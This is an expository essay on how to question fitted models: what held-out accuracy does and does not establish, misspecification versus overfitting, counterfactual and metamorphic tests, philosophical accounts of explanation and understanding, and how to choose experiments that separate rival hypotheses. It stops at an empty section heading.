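# Questioning a Fitted Model: What-If Tests, Held-Out Accuracy and Where a Model Should Not Be Used

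## What a held-out score measures and what it leaves open

A fitted model is a formula or computer program whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, are set using data. A straight line fitted to a set of points has two parameters, a slope and an intercept, and a large language model has billions. Doctors, physicists, banks and employers rely on fitted models, and their usual evidence is a held-out score, which is the model's accuracy on data that its builders took from the same source but did not use for fitting. Another way to examine a model is to change something, such as an input or a number inside the model, and check whether the output changes as it should. A model can have a high held-out score and still do badly on these tests, because the score only measures accuracy on data from the same source.

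Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, work through a small case with records from Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. Their simplest model predicts a student's mathematics grade from the same student's grade in Portuguese:

mathematics = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese − 12.55)

The model predicts 10.46 for a student with the average Portuguese grade, 12.55, and about 12.3 for a student with a 15. Its mean squared error on held-out students was 16.0, a typical miss of four grade points. A neural network that used every recorded attribute, including age and parents' education, reduced the error to 8.9, a typical miss of about three points.

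### What the score establishes

The held-out error of a model f is the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over n held-out cases, where x is a case's input, y is its true answer and ℓ measures how far the prediction misses. People want to know the expected error, which is the same average taken over an endless supply of new cases from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together justify inferring the expected error from the held-out error. The held-out cases must be independent of the model, which rules out using them in the fitting; they must be independent draws from a single distribution; and there must be enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice, but they require a larger sample.

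By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that a classifier's accuracy on n held-out cases differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). With 10,000 cases, the chance of being off by more than two percentage points is below one in a thousand. The inequality holds regardless of how the model works, so its builders need not understand the model or the process it imitates. This is a large part of why held-out testing spread so widely, and also why a score by itself carries so little information about the model's workings or that process.

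Held-out scores remain fairly useful even when the test data is not independent of the models. For years, computer-vision researchers tuned their methods against the same test images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In 2019 Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set following the original procedure, and established models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that on newer substitutes, including one from 2026, absolute scores also fall sharply while rankings hold. This evidence suggests that a score is a better guide to which of two models is more accurate than to how accurate either will be on other data.

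A poor score needs to be interpreted as carefully as a good one. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict six outcomes in the lives of 15-year-olds, using a survey of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best result for any outcome was 0.23. The scores could be low because life outcomes are unpredictable, because the survey missed features that matter, or because the sample was too small, and the scores alone cannot rule out the last two explanations.

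Builders with little data often use cross-validation instead of a single held-out set. They split the data into, say, ten parts, fit the model ten times with a different part left out each time, and average the errors on the left-out parts. Each fit produces a slightly different model. As *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) points out, the result estimates the average performance of the fitting procedure, and the model that goes into use may perform better or worse.

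A held-out score describes performance on new cases from the same source, and a source covers only some inputs. A model's data support is the region of inputs where its training data lie. Few students in the Portuguese schools had a grade below 8 or above 17 in Portuguese, and Freiesleben and colleagues found that for those grades the true average in mathematics might be far from the neural network's estimate. Such a gap would hardly affect the held-out error, because students with those grades are just as rare in the held-out data.

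### A straight line fitted to a curve

The difference between a good score and a sound model is easiest to see when the true relationship is known. Suppose that y = x² exactly, that the data have x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that we fit a straight line by least squares. The slope of the best line is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. The average of x^k is 1/(k+1), so the covariance is 1/4 − (1/2 × 1/3) = 1/12, the variance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and the slope is 1. With a slope of 1, the intercept is the average of y minus the average of x, which is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. The fitted line is y = x − 1/6.

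The line accounts for 94% of the variation in y (R² = 0.94), and any large held-out sample from the interval will give the same figure. Within the interval, the line's error is never more than 1/6. At x = 3, outside the interval, the line predicts 2.83, but the true value is 9.

If the data had come from x between 2 and 3, the best line would have had a slope of 5 and an intercept of −6.17. That line has an even higher R², above 0.99, but at x = 0 it predicts −6.17, where the true value is 0. Ding's textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) works through the same example for three intervals, adding random noise to y, which leaves the best lines unchanged. The table shows those three intervals and two more, with R² values for data without noise.

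| Where x lay | Best line | R² on held-out data | Output at x = 3 (truth: 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | y = −x − 0.17 | 0.94 | −3.17 |
| −1 to 1 | y = 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0 to 1 | y = x − 0.17 | 0.94 | 2.83 |
| 0 to 3 | y = 3x − 1.5 | 0.94 | 7.5 |
| 2 to 3 | y = 5x − 6.17 | 0.997 | 8.83 |

A researcher with data from −1 to 0 would report that y falls as x rises, while one with data from −1 to 1 would report that x has no bearing on y. Both would have done the arithmetic correctly, using data from the same curve. Three of the five lines have an R² of 0.94, although their slopes are −1, 1 and 3.

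In *Models as Approximations, Part I*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) prove in general that the slopes of a best-fitting linear model depend on where the inputs lay if and only if the true average relationship is nonlinear. Two studies with the same variables and the same model can therefore report different slopes without contradicting each other. With one input, a reader can see why by comparing the two ranges, but Buja and colleagues consider the cause virtually impossible to diagnose with many inputs from the summary statistics that studies usually publish.

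Held-out data contain more information than the score. Plotting the errors of the line y = x − 1/6 against x shows a U shape, with the truth above the line at both ends of the interval and below it in the middle. *Linear Model and Extensions* recommends this kind of plot. How much it reveals depends on the noise and the range of x. If y has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, a test for curvature needs roughly 1,400 observations between 0 and 1 to have an 80% chance of detecting the bend, but only about twenty between 0 and 3. Buja and colleagues add that in models with many inputs, the errors tend to look the way the model assumes, whatever the truth is. Even a plot that shows the bend between 0 and 1 contains no information about x = 3.

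### Overfitting, misspecification and underspecification

Overfitting, the best-known fault of fitted models, is different from the line's failure and has a different remedy. For any ten points with distinct x values, some polynomial of degree nine or less passes through all of them. If we fit such a polynomial to ten noisy observations of y = x², its error on those points is zero because it has fitted the noise as well as the signal. Between the points, it can swing widely. A held-out score immediately reveals this problem, and more data fixes it. With many thousands of observations, the same kind of polynomial settles close to x², which is one of the curves its parameters can produce.

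A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. A straight line fitted to x² is misspecified because no slope and intercept produce that curve, and a million observations between 0 and 1 would only pin the slope down more precisely at 1. Jacob Steinhardt's essay *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, which uses the same example, contrasts this with overfitting. In overfitting, there is too little data and noise drives the estimate, whereas a misspecified model can go wrong even with plenty of data because the best-performing parameters differ from one situation to another. Data from a wider interval would help expose the fault, but fixing it requires a different model.

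We can choose how strictly to define "matches the process". Steinhardt requires only that the model reproduce the true distribution of y for each x. In *Unknown Unknowns*, a review of machine learning in physics, Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026) also require the right hidden variables and causal structure. By that standard, a model can pass every available test of fit and still be misspecified, and they accept that observational tests cannot detect such a case. The stricter standard is needed for what-if questions because their answers depend on the process itself, not only on the pattern it left in the data.

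A fitting problem is underspecified when models with equal held-out scores give different results on other questions. For example, a curve that follows x² up to x = 1 and then stays flat at 1 scores the same as x² on data between 0 and 1. At x = 3, the flattened curve gives 1 and x² gives 9. In this case, the remedy is to collect data beyond x = 1.

Sometimes no such data exist. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on models for robot manipulation, gives an example. A robot can take either of two actions, and the outcome depends on a random quantity U that follows a bell curve centred on zero. In one model, both actions lead to U. In the other, the first action leads to U and the second to −U. Because the bell curve is symmetric, each action produces the same spread of outcomes in both models, so no record of actions and their results, however long, favours either model. Even a randomised experiment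 would find an average difference of zero between the actions under both. But the models disagree about what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. If it took the first action and the outcome was 1.3, the second action would have led to 1.3 according to one model and −1.3 according to the other.

### Questions about the model and questions about the world

A what-if question, or counterfactual question, asks what a model would output, or what the world would do, if something were different. A question about the model can change its input, its internal representation or its fitting, and the fitted line is simple enough to show all three. Changing the input to x = 3 gives an output of 2.83. The internal representation is the parameters, latent variables or activations in which a model holds information between input and output. Setting the line's slope to zero makes the output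 −1/6 for every x, so the output depends on x only through the slope. Refitting the line on data from between 2 and 3 changes the slope from 1 to 5.

Researchers run what-if tests on neural networks too. They cover part of a photograph with a grey square, disturb a component inside the network while it runs, or delete a training example and retrain, then see how the prediction changes. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that these are all one technique, perturbation, which separate research communities developed under different terms. In practice, they differ in how much computation they need, since changing an input takes one more run of the model, while deleting training examples one by one takes a full retraining for each.

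Anyone with access to the model can answer all these questions by running it or fitting it again. Questions about the world are harder. In the school formula, raising a student's Portuguese grade from 12 to 15 raises the predicted mathematics grade by 2.3 points. This doesn't show that extra Portuguese lessons would raise the student's actual mathematics grade, because both grades may depend on something like diligence, which the lessons might not change. Nobody can observe the same student both with and without the lessons, so researchers who want to know their effect have to compare groups and rely on assumptions about what else differs between them.

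Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, use hiring to distinguish questions about the world from statements about a model. Their example of the first is "Does race affect the probability of being invited to a job interview?", and their example of the second is that an applicant's prediction would change from rejection to invitation if the résumé had listed Python and AI. The distinction is easy to blur, even when explaining it. In their second pair of examples, on risk scores in criminal justice, they class the question of whether the algorithm is biased against African-Americans as one about the world, although its subject is an algorithm.

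The kind of answer wanted usually depends on the purpose of the inquiry. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish the auditor, who already has facts or standards to check the model against, from the scientist, who hopes to learn something new from it, and they advise scientists to audit a model before trusting it. The two purposes can call for different tools. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compared two ways of dividing the credit for a prediction among a model's inputs. One was more useful for someone trying to change the model's output, while the other, applied to a sparse model of gene-activity data, recovered more of the features that truly mattered.

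Confusing the two kinds of question leads to bad advice. Shmueli and colleagues warn that explanations drawn from a predictive model can suggest changes that have no causal effect. Adding "Python" to a résumé may well change the model's output from rejection to invitation, but it will not make the applicant better at the job.

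## Why answering what-if questions is taken as a test of understanding

A hiring model that responds to the word "Python" may pick good applicants most of the time. But some philosophers and machine-learning researchers would deny that it understands what makes someone good at the job, because adding the word changes its output but not the applicant's ability. Their argument grew out of objections to an older theory of explanation in the philosophy of science.

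### Expecting an event and explaining it

Carl Hempel, the best-known advocate of the older theory, held that we explain an event by deducing it from a law of nature and the particular circumstances. He thought an explanation produces understanding by showing that the event was to be expected. James Woodward, in *Explanation*, reviews the counterexamples that followed. Anyone who knows how light travels can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun. They can also deduce the height from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. Hempel's rules would also let birth-control pills explain why a particular man did not become pregnant, because no man who takes them becomes pregnant.

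Both of these are excellent as predictions. A formula that worked out heights from shadows would have a nearly perfect held-out score. Woodward argues that both get the pattern of dependence wrong. If we lengthen the pole, the shadow lengthens too, but if we lengthen the shadow by moving the light, the pole stays the same. If the man stops taking the pills, he still won't become pregnant. According to Woodward (1997), a good explanation can answer a range of "what if things had been different" questions. It shows how the outcome would have changed if the conditions had changed.

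The philosopher Wesley Salmon's barometer example shows how the point applies to fitted models. Suppose that air pressure is low on one day in five, that storms follow on 80% of low-pressure days and 5% of other days, and that the barometer always reads the pressure correctly. A rule that forecasts a storm whenever the barometer reads low is right on 92% of days. A rule based on the pressure itself makes the same forecast every day, so no held-out sample can distinguish the two. But if someone set the barometer's needle by tossing a coin each morning, the pressure rule would still be right on 92% of days, while the barometer rule would be right on only 50%.

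The argument against relying on scores then runs as follows:

1. To understand something is, at least in part, to know how it would differ if its causes differed.
2. A held-out score averages over cases from one source, where the causes vary only as they happened to vary in that source.
3. Two models can therefore have equal scores and give different answers about changed causes, as the two storm rules do.
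4. So a score cannot certify understanding, and wrong answers to what-if questions count against it.

Step 2 follows from what a held-out score is, and the barometer example establishes step 3. Philosophers disagree about step 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* treats interventionist accounts, such as Woodward's, as one of three kinds of causal account, and some philosophers do not start from causes at all. Philip Kitcher argued that to explain is to derive as many facts as possible from a few patterns of argument, used repeatedly. On that view, a model that summarised its subject compactly enough might deserve credit for understanding even if it could not be used to answer any question about changed causes.

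Woodward replies that many economical summaries carry no causal information. If psychologists know how strongly each of 20 intelligence tests is related to a single common factor, they can derive all 190 correlations between pairs of tests from those 20 numbers, but they still won't know what causes anyone's results. This seems a good reply to the claim that economy is enough for understanding, though it leaves open whether economy is part of it.

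### Steinhardt's criterion

Jacob Steinhardt reached a similar position from statistics. When a model is misspecified, none of its parameter values is the true one, so it is unclear what getting the parameters right would mean. Steinhardt proposes to call a parameter value good if it makes good predictions on many counterfactual test distributions. A low held-out error suggests that the average loss ℓ(f(x), y) is small under the source distribution P, while Steinhardt's criterion requires it to be small under every distribution Q in some larger set. The barometer rule meets this criterion if the set contains only ordinary days, but fails it if the set also includes days when someone has moved the needle.

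A model that meets this standard will correctly predict the effects of an intervention if the intervention leads to one of the distributions in the set. The standard also constrains quantities that nobody observes directly. Suppose an economist infers people's taste for cold drinks from their purchases, without a record of the temperature. The inferred tastes will partly reflect the weather, and they may predict purchases well until the weather changes. To predict purchases well across many kinds of weather, the model would have to correctly infer any feature of the real tastes that would affect a purchase in one of the situations considered. It could still be wrong about other features.

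Steinhardt offers the criterion as a goal and admits that it is unclear how to train a model to meet it, since the counterfactual cases are usually not observed. Steinhardt cites the Turing test, in which an examiner converses with a machine, as one precedent. The test has flaws, but the examiner can set up hypothetical situations and ask about them, whereas most benchmarks at the time tested one type of prediction repeatedly on a fixed distribution.

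### Understanding in a model and understanding of a model

Whether a model understands storms is a separate question from whether a forecaster understands the model. The barometer rule fits in one sentence, so any forecaster can understand it completely, but it contains nothing about what causes storms. A large neural network might capture a good deal about what causes storms in a form that no forecaster can follow.

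In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, David Freeborn (2026) defines what it means for a model itself to understand something. A system understands a property of a target if it contains an adequate internal model of the target, stable links connect that internal model to the target, and the system can use the internal model to work out the property without having memorised the answers. Researchers have looked for internal models of this kind in networks trained on Othello games, taxi routes and planetary orbits. To check for memorisation, Freeborn suggests changing features that should not matter and seeing whether the predictions stay roughly the same. On this account, understanding comes in degrees, and a system has more of it if its predictions hold under a wider range of changes. Freeborn thinks that current deep networks often understand in this sense, but that their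 understanding is fragmented, with few principles that apply across a whole subject.

The definition is deliberately minimal. It leaves causal understanding for later work, and even the barometer rule might qualify if the changes considered don't include moving the needle. One of Freeborn's examples also shows how hard it can be to separate the model's understanding from the investigator's. A small network used 262,144 points in space to learn a formula whose value is zero on the surface of a doughnut. A separate program then extracted the learned surface and counted its holes, and Freeborn credits the whole system with understanding that a doughnut has one hole. The definition requires the system to derive the answer itself, so analyses that only an investigator performs don't count. Freeborn's main text lists the program as part of the system, but a footnote describes its surface-extracting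 step as a tool of the human investigator. If the footnote is right, the network learned the shape, but a person worked out that it had one hole.

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Andrés Páez (2020) distinguishes between knowing why something happens and understanding why. Someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the Earth knows why it is warming. But Páez would say that they do not understand why if they cannot say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa. Answering such questions requires some grasp of how the atmosphere works. Páez concludes that understanding one of a model's decisions likewise requires some understanding of the model itself.

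This leads Páez to claim that changing a model's inputs and watching its outputs is not genuine counterfactual reasoning, which draws on knowledge of how the model works. It supports only generalisations from a few trials. For example, the fitted line y = x − 1/6 gives −0.17 at x = 0 and 0.83 at x = 1. A user who knows that the model is a straight line can work out its output for every other x from these two values, but without that knowledge the user can't be certain of any other output.

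I think Páez is right about what the user understands, but that is no objection to testing the model with what-if questions. Someone who moves the barometer's needle can find that the rule fails by checking whether a storm came, without any theory of how the rule works.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that what a person can learn about the world with a model's help depends on the evidence linking the model to the phenomenon. In the storm example, that evidence would be what meteorologists know about pressure and storms, and printing out the rule would add nothing to it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, credit Sullivan with showing that what people can understand with a language model depends notably on how much understanding there is in the model.

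In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that people could evaluate a model by its inner workings if they could read them reliably. Two models can behave identically even when one reasons soundly and the other relies on brittle shortcuts. Lee, Liu and colleagues imagine a translation system trained on texts in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. One of its neurons, a small computing unit inside the network, is active whenever the system chooses a masculine word. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to males, which would not. To find out which, a researcher would have to try sentences unlike the training data, with a doctor who isn't male or a male who isn't a doctor.

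Lee and colleagues ask that an interpretation be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict behaviour in new conditions. They rate four families of methods against these standards, and none meets all three. Reading a model's attention weights, which show how much each part of the input influences the processing of another, meets none of them. Training probes, small models that read a quantity from a larger model's internal representation, clearly meets only reproducibility. These ratings are a position paper's judgements, not experimental results, but they count against treating a plausible account of how a model works as evidence that the model is sound.

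The paper also describes a case where such an account proved unreliable. In natural language inference, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. In 2018, researchers found that models could often give the correct answer on popular datasets after seeing only one of the two sentences, which suggested that high scores came from a shortcut. Work from 2022 showed that models trained on both sentences do not necessarily use the shortcut, even when it is available. Finding the flaw in the data therefore did not show that a particular model relied on it, which had to be tested separately.

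### The case for predictive accuracy

The statistician Leo Breiman gave the classic defence of accuracy scores in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians assumed a formula for how nature had produced the data and then interpreted the fitted parameters. Breiman objected that their conclusions were about the formula, and would be wrong about nature if the formula imitated it poorly. In one study of university salaries, a regression with 25 measures of academic performance gave a statistically significant coefficient for gender. According to Breiman, people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination with little regard for whether a linear formula suited the data. Breiman's own test was to compare the model's output for a case with what nature produced for the same case.

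One medical example uses data on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 facts about each. Predicting that every patient survives would be wrong for 20.6% of them. Logistic regression, a standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes, had a held-out error of 17.4%, and variables 7 and 11 looked most important from its coefficients. When Breiman ran it with only those two, the error rose to 22.9%, which is worse than predicting that everyone survives. A random forest, which takes a vote among many randomly varied decision trees, had an error of 12.3%, and variables 12 and 17 looked most important in it. With either of those variables alone, the forest's error was 14.3%.

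The gap between the two full models is about eight patients, so this is a small example, but the model that doctors found easier to interpret had misled them, and only the error rates revealed this. Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand the result.

Scores have other advantages that any rival test has to match. They take little computation, since each held-out case needs only one run of the model. Two teams with the same data can compare their scores without agreeing on a theory of the subject, and an appealing story about how a model works cannot raise its score. Every held-out case also has an observed outcome, while many what-if questions do not. For example, nobody can ever see what would have happened if the robot had taken the other action. Anyone grading answers to such questions has to rely on a theory, which may be worse than the model being tested.

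But Breiman also held that more accurate models give more reliable information about the process behind the data, and that claim is harder to defend in general. The statistician Galit Shmueli argues that explaining and predicting call for different modelling choices. Suppose that exposure to a virus accounts for 50% of the variation in how ill people become, and that their temperature, which rises with the illness, accounts for 90%. A doctor who wants to predict how ill patients are should use temperature. Someone who wants to explain or prevent the illness should use exposure, even though it predicts less accurately, because a drug that lowers the temperature leaves the infection in place.

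Breiman's paper contains evidence of the same limit. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and Breiman noted that many of the resulting equations generally have errors within 1% of the best but differ in which variables appear to matter. A small neural network, fitted 100 times to the same data from different random starting points, reached 32 different solutions with about equal test error. Test error gives no basis for choosing between such models. Judea Pearl, a pioneer of the mathematics of causation, recalls in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020) being unhappy with the emphasis on prediction when the paper appeared.

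Breiman also used a what-if question to learn about the forest. To measure a variable's importance, he shuffled its values among the patients and recorded how much the error rose, in effect asking how well the model would do if that variable carried no information. Variables 12 and 17 were highly correlated, and the forest did no better with both than with either one. The shuffling therefore showed what the forest used, but not whether either variable affected survival.

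### Which distributions count

Steinhardt's criterion is itself about prediction. If its set of distributions contains only the one the data came from, meeting the criterion is the same as having a good held-out score. Much of the disagreement is therefore over which distributions belong in the set. Breiman's comparison between nature and the model also works on days when someone has moved the barometer needle, since anyone can wait and see whether a storm comes. The theory behind held-out testing excludes those days because it assumes that all cases come from the same distribution.

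Whether this assumption is acceptable depends on what the model is for. If nobody touches the barometer and the forecaster only wants to know whether to carry an umbrella, accuracy on ordinary days is enough. Páez similarly concedes that people using book and film recommendations may be satisfied with accurate suggestions and not need to understand them. But for medical or parole decisions, Páez argues that past reliability is not enough to justify trust, because patterns in old data may not hold in new data.

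The set of situations can also be too large. Freeborn points out that a physicist who catches balls easily on Earth would probably miss them on the Moon, and few people would conclude that the physicist does not understand how a ball moves. A wrong answer about a remote situation is only weak evidence of poor understanding unless there was some reason to expect the model to cover that situation. Any model will fail somewhere, so whoever runs the test has to justify the choice of situations, preferably before seeing the answers.

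Some what-if questions do not fit this scheme. The two models of the robot disagree only about what would have happened if it had taken the other action, so they predict equally well on every distribution an experimenter could produce by choosing between the actions. Neither Steinhardt's criterion nor a held-out score can distinguish them.

### Whether what-if questions get around misspecification

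Ilya Shpitser, a researcher in causal inference at Johns Hopkins University, raised two objections in the comments on Steinhardt's essay. One concerns a remark that some people define causation as robust correlation. Siblings' eye colours have a fairly stable correlation, but neither sibling's eye colour causes the other's. Steinhardt's essay partly answers this objection by saying that the set of situations should include the relevant intervention when the question is causal. Giving one sibling coloured contact lenses, for example, would break the correlation. But a model can pass tests on many naturally occurring distributions and still be wrong about causes if none of them includes the intervention.

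Shpitser's other objection is that counterfactuals do not avoid the problem of misspecification. Researchers sometimes want to estimate a counterfactual, and a misspecified model is one of the things that can make that estimate wrong.

The straight line fitted to y = x² is an example of this. If we require good predictions over the whole range from 0 to 3, the best line is y = 3x − 1.5. It does far better at x = 3 than the line fitted between 0 and 1, but within that interval its mean squared error is 0.45, which is 81 times that of the earlier line and about five times the error from guessing the average of y there. No straight line stays within 1.1 of the curve everywhere between 0 and 3, so we can use the criterion to reject every line but not to find a better model.

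The criterion can therefore still detect misspecification when someone can check the answers. To protect against misspecification, Shpitser recommends a different approach, multiply robust estimation. Suppose some people did not answer a survey, and a researcher wants the average answer that everyone would have given. The researcher fits one model of who responds and another of what people answer, then combines them so that, with enough data, the estimate is accurate if either model is correct. This works only if the recorded facts about people account for who responded, and it fails if both models are wrong.

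Another commenter on the essay pointed out that a model can do well on its usual data and badly on altered data without being misspecified, if it was fitted to too little data. A wrong answer at x = 3 could come from the straight line or from a polynomial overfitted to ten points, so the answer alone is not enough to tell whether the model was misspecified or had too little data.

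## Choosing the question and fixing the expected answer

A wrong answer counts against a model only if there was good reason to expect a different one. Testers should therefore write down the expected answer before they query the model, because people who have already seen the output can usually think of a reason it makes sense. Researchers auditing a stroke model wrote down their rules for judging its answers before they queried it.

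The questions to ask depend on what the model is for. Suppose a hospital has a model that estimates each intensive-care patient's risk of dying. If nurses will use it to decide whom to check first, the questions can cover changes that will occur in use, such as worsening organ function or a laboratory switching to different units. If managers want to know whether an extra drug would save lives, they are asking about the drug's real effect, so the expected answer has to come from evidence about the drug. In *PRAXA*, Gathani, Li and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on what-if analysis and found both purposes. About 30% of 134 studies aimed to interpret or debug a model, and 17% aimed to assess the effects of interventions.

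For each change on the list, the testers record the expected answer, the reason for it, and a tolerance, which is how far the output may differ from the expected answer before they count it as a violation.

### Where expected answers come from

Software engineers often have to test programs whose correct output nobody knows, and since 1998 they have had a technique for this called metamorphic testing. As *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains, the tester specifies how the output should change when the input changes in a certain way, without having to know the correct output. For example, nobody knows a patient's exact risk of dying, but doctors know that it should not decrease when the patient's organs start to fail. The tester can check whether a model meets this expectation on every patient record in the hospital.

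Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, list twelve expectations for intensive-care models, most of them known directions of effect taken from clinical guidelines. For example, adding two points to a patient's SOFA score, which measures organ failure, must not lower the predicted risk of death by more than 0.01. Where a change should make no difference, they allow the output to move by up to 0.05. They also want two or three intensive-care doctors to review each expectation, and a check that the direction holds in real patient data, but neither has happened yet.

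Their pilot study, on 61 test patients from a heart-disease dataset, shows how much the tolerance matters. When they raised blood pressure by 15 points, a logistic regression lowered the predicted risk by more than 0.01 for 67% of the patients. Raising one input in this kind of model moves everyone's risk in the same direction, so the risk must have fallen for the other 33% too, by 0.01 or less. With a tolerance of zero, the violation rate would have been 100%.

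An expected answer has to specify what the model's output means as well as which way it should move. The pilot's three models ranked patients well but violated the five expectations at rates from 0% to 87%. These rates may be weak evidence about the models, because the outcome codes may have been reversed. Wu and colleagues report disease in 54.5% of the 303 patients, while the original Cleveland records show it in 139, or 46%. A widely used copy of the data reverses the codes. If the pilot used that copy, its models were predicting the absence of disease, and their output should have fallen as blood pressure rose.

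Another source is invariance, where a change should make no difference. A temperature forecast should not depend on whether the readings are in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so a model f should satisfy f(ax + b) = a·f(x) + b for any positive a. With a = 1.8 and b = 32, a forecast of 20°C must become 68°F. *Severe but Harmless* (2026) proves that this holds for forecasters that subtract the mean of the past readings, divide by their standard deviation, forecast, and then reverse both steps. The standardised readings are identical in either unit, so the model receives no information about the unit. Chronos-2, a widely used forecasting model from Amazon, standardises its inputs like this. It would pass the test however badly it forecast the weather, so a pass shows only that the conversion works.

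Even here, the tolerance should not be exactly zero. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues, 2026) notes that programs often add a small fixed constant to the number they divide by, which makes the invariance approximate. A constant of 0.00001 hardly affects readings with a standard deviation of 1, but it halves the standardised values of readings whose standard deviation is also 0.00001.

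*Robustness is Important* (2025) suggests that when a model's fitting involves some randomness, an irrelevant change should not move a prediction by more than that randomness does. TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables, is not fully invariant to the order of rows and columns, although its designers intended it to be. Testers also need a reason to expect a prediction to stay the same. *Twice Upon a Time* (2026) gives the example of reversing a series of readings, which turns a rising trend into a falling one. A model that gives the same answer both ways may be ignoring the trend.

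A tester can also get an expected answer by comparing two situations with the same state, which is the set of facts that determine everything that can follow. Two taxi journeys that end at the same corner leave the driver with the same streets to choose from, so a model of the city should allow the same next turns after both. The tester does not need to know the right answer, only that the two answers should match. If a model gives 30% and 50% for what must be the same probability, at least one figure is wrong by at least ten points. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (2026) uses this kind of reasoning to work out the minimum error of models that make predictions from tables, without knowing what process produced the data. All the leading models broke both of its consistency requirements on every dataset.

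Physical laws give more exact expectations. In deep water, swell with a period of 15 seconds carries its energy about 1,000 kilometres a day, and swell with a shorter period travels more slowly. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) describes a test in which researchers placed patches of swell in an otherwise calm ocean. The training data contained no swell without wind-driven waves, so the model could not repeat a case from training, but its waves still behaved realistically.

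Passing such tests is limited evidence that a model is correct, because scientists can usually check only some of the laws that govern a system, as *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) argues. For example, a simulated pendulum can conserve energy perfectly and still swing at the wrong rate.

The most direct source of an expected answer is an intervention whose result someone has measured. For years, women who took hormones after the menopause had less heart disease than women who did not. In 2002, a randomised trial of about 16,600 women found slightly more heart disease among those who received oestrogen and progestin. A model fitted to the earlier records would have predicted a benefit, when it should have predicted the slight increase found in the trial. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) applies a similar check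 to forecasting models in a preregistered audit, comparing each model's implied effect of an intervention with a known effect.

### Choosing questions that separate rival accounts

An expected answer can be sound and still not be worth checking. Suppose a sealed program follows either the pressure rule or the barometer rule for storms, and a forecaster wants to know which. We would expect the same results from either rule on ordinary days, so testing the program on another thousand of them would not help. Setting the barometer's needle by coin toss would help, because the program should then be 92% accurate if it follows the pressure rule and 50% accurate if it follows the barometer rule.

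Guo (2026), in *MECHVAR*, turns this idea into a rule for choosing experiments. The investigator lists the possible accounts h, gives each a probability p(h), and writes down the result m_h(e) that each one forecasts for every available experiment e. The score of an experiment is the variance of these forecasts:

V(e) = Σ p(h) × (m_h(e) − μ(e))²

Here μ(e) is the average forecast, weighted by the probabilities. If the two accounts of the storm program are equally likely, an ordinary day scores 0 and the coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.42² = 0.044. The investigator runs the experiment with the highest score, raises the probability of the accounts whose forecasts were close to the result, and repeats. When all results have the same amount of random noise, this rule leads to the same choices as one that the statisticians George Box and William Hill published in 1967.

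Guo tested the rule on simulated problems, each with five accounts, ten possible experiments and a limit of four experiments. In 58% of cases, one of the wrong accounts started with an unfair advantage. The table shows how often each way of choosing experiments identified the true account. "Favourite first" picks the experiment that best separates the leading account from the average of the rest, and "information gain" picks the one expected to reduce uncertainty most.

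| Condition | Random choice | Favourite first | Information gain | Guo's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts and noise level correct | 95.9% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate errors in the forecasts | 75.3% | 91.1% | 94.1% | 94.3% |
| Large errors in the forecasts | 50.3% | 63.8% | 64.6% | 65.4% |
| Noise three times the assumed level | 73.8% | 92.1% | 94.2% | 94.7% |

The quality of the forecasts mattered far more than the choice between the better rules. Guo's rule did 35 percentage points worse when forecast errors were large, with a standard deviation more than four times that of the assumed noise. Its lead over information gain was never statistically significant. Its lead over favourite first was significant with moderate forecast errors and with tripled noise, but not with large forecast errors.

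In another experiment, Guo planted two shortcuts in a dataset of handwritten digits and used tests such as removing or scrambling a shortcut to work out which cues a classifier relied on. A single test identified the right account 89% of the time when chosen by Guo's rule, 83% when chosen at random, and only 62% when chosen because the classifier's expected accuracy on it was highest. A test gives little information about which cues a classifier relies on if the classifier is likely to do well on it regardless.

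None of these methods can identify the true account if it is missing from the list. The probabilities always add up to one, so a wrong account will have the highest probability. It is sensible to check how close that account's forecasts were to the results, since a large miss suggests that the list is incomplete or the forecasts are poor.

### How many queries are enough

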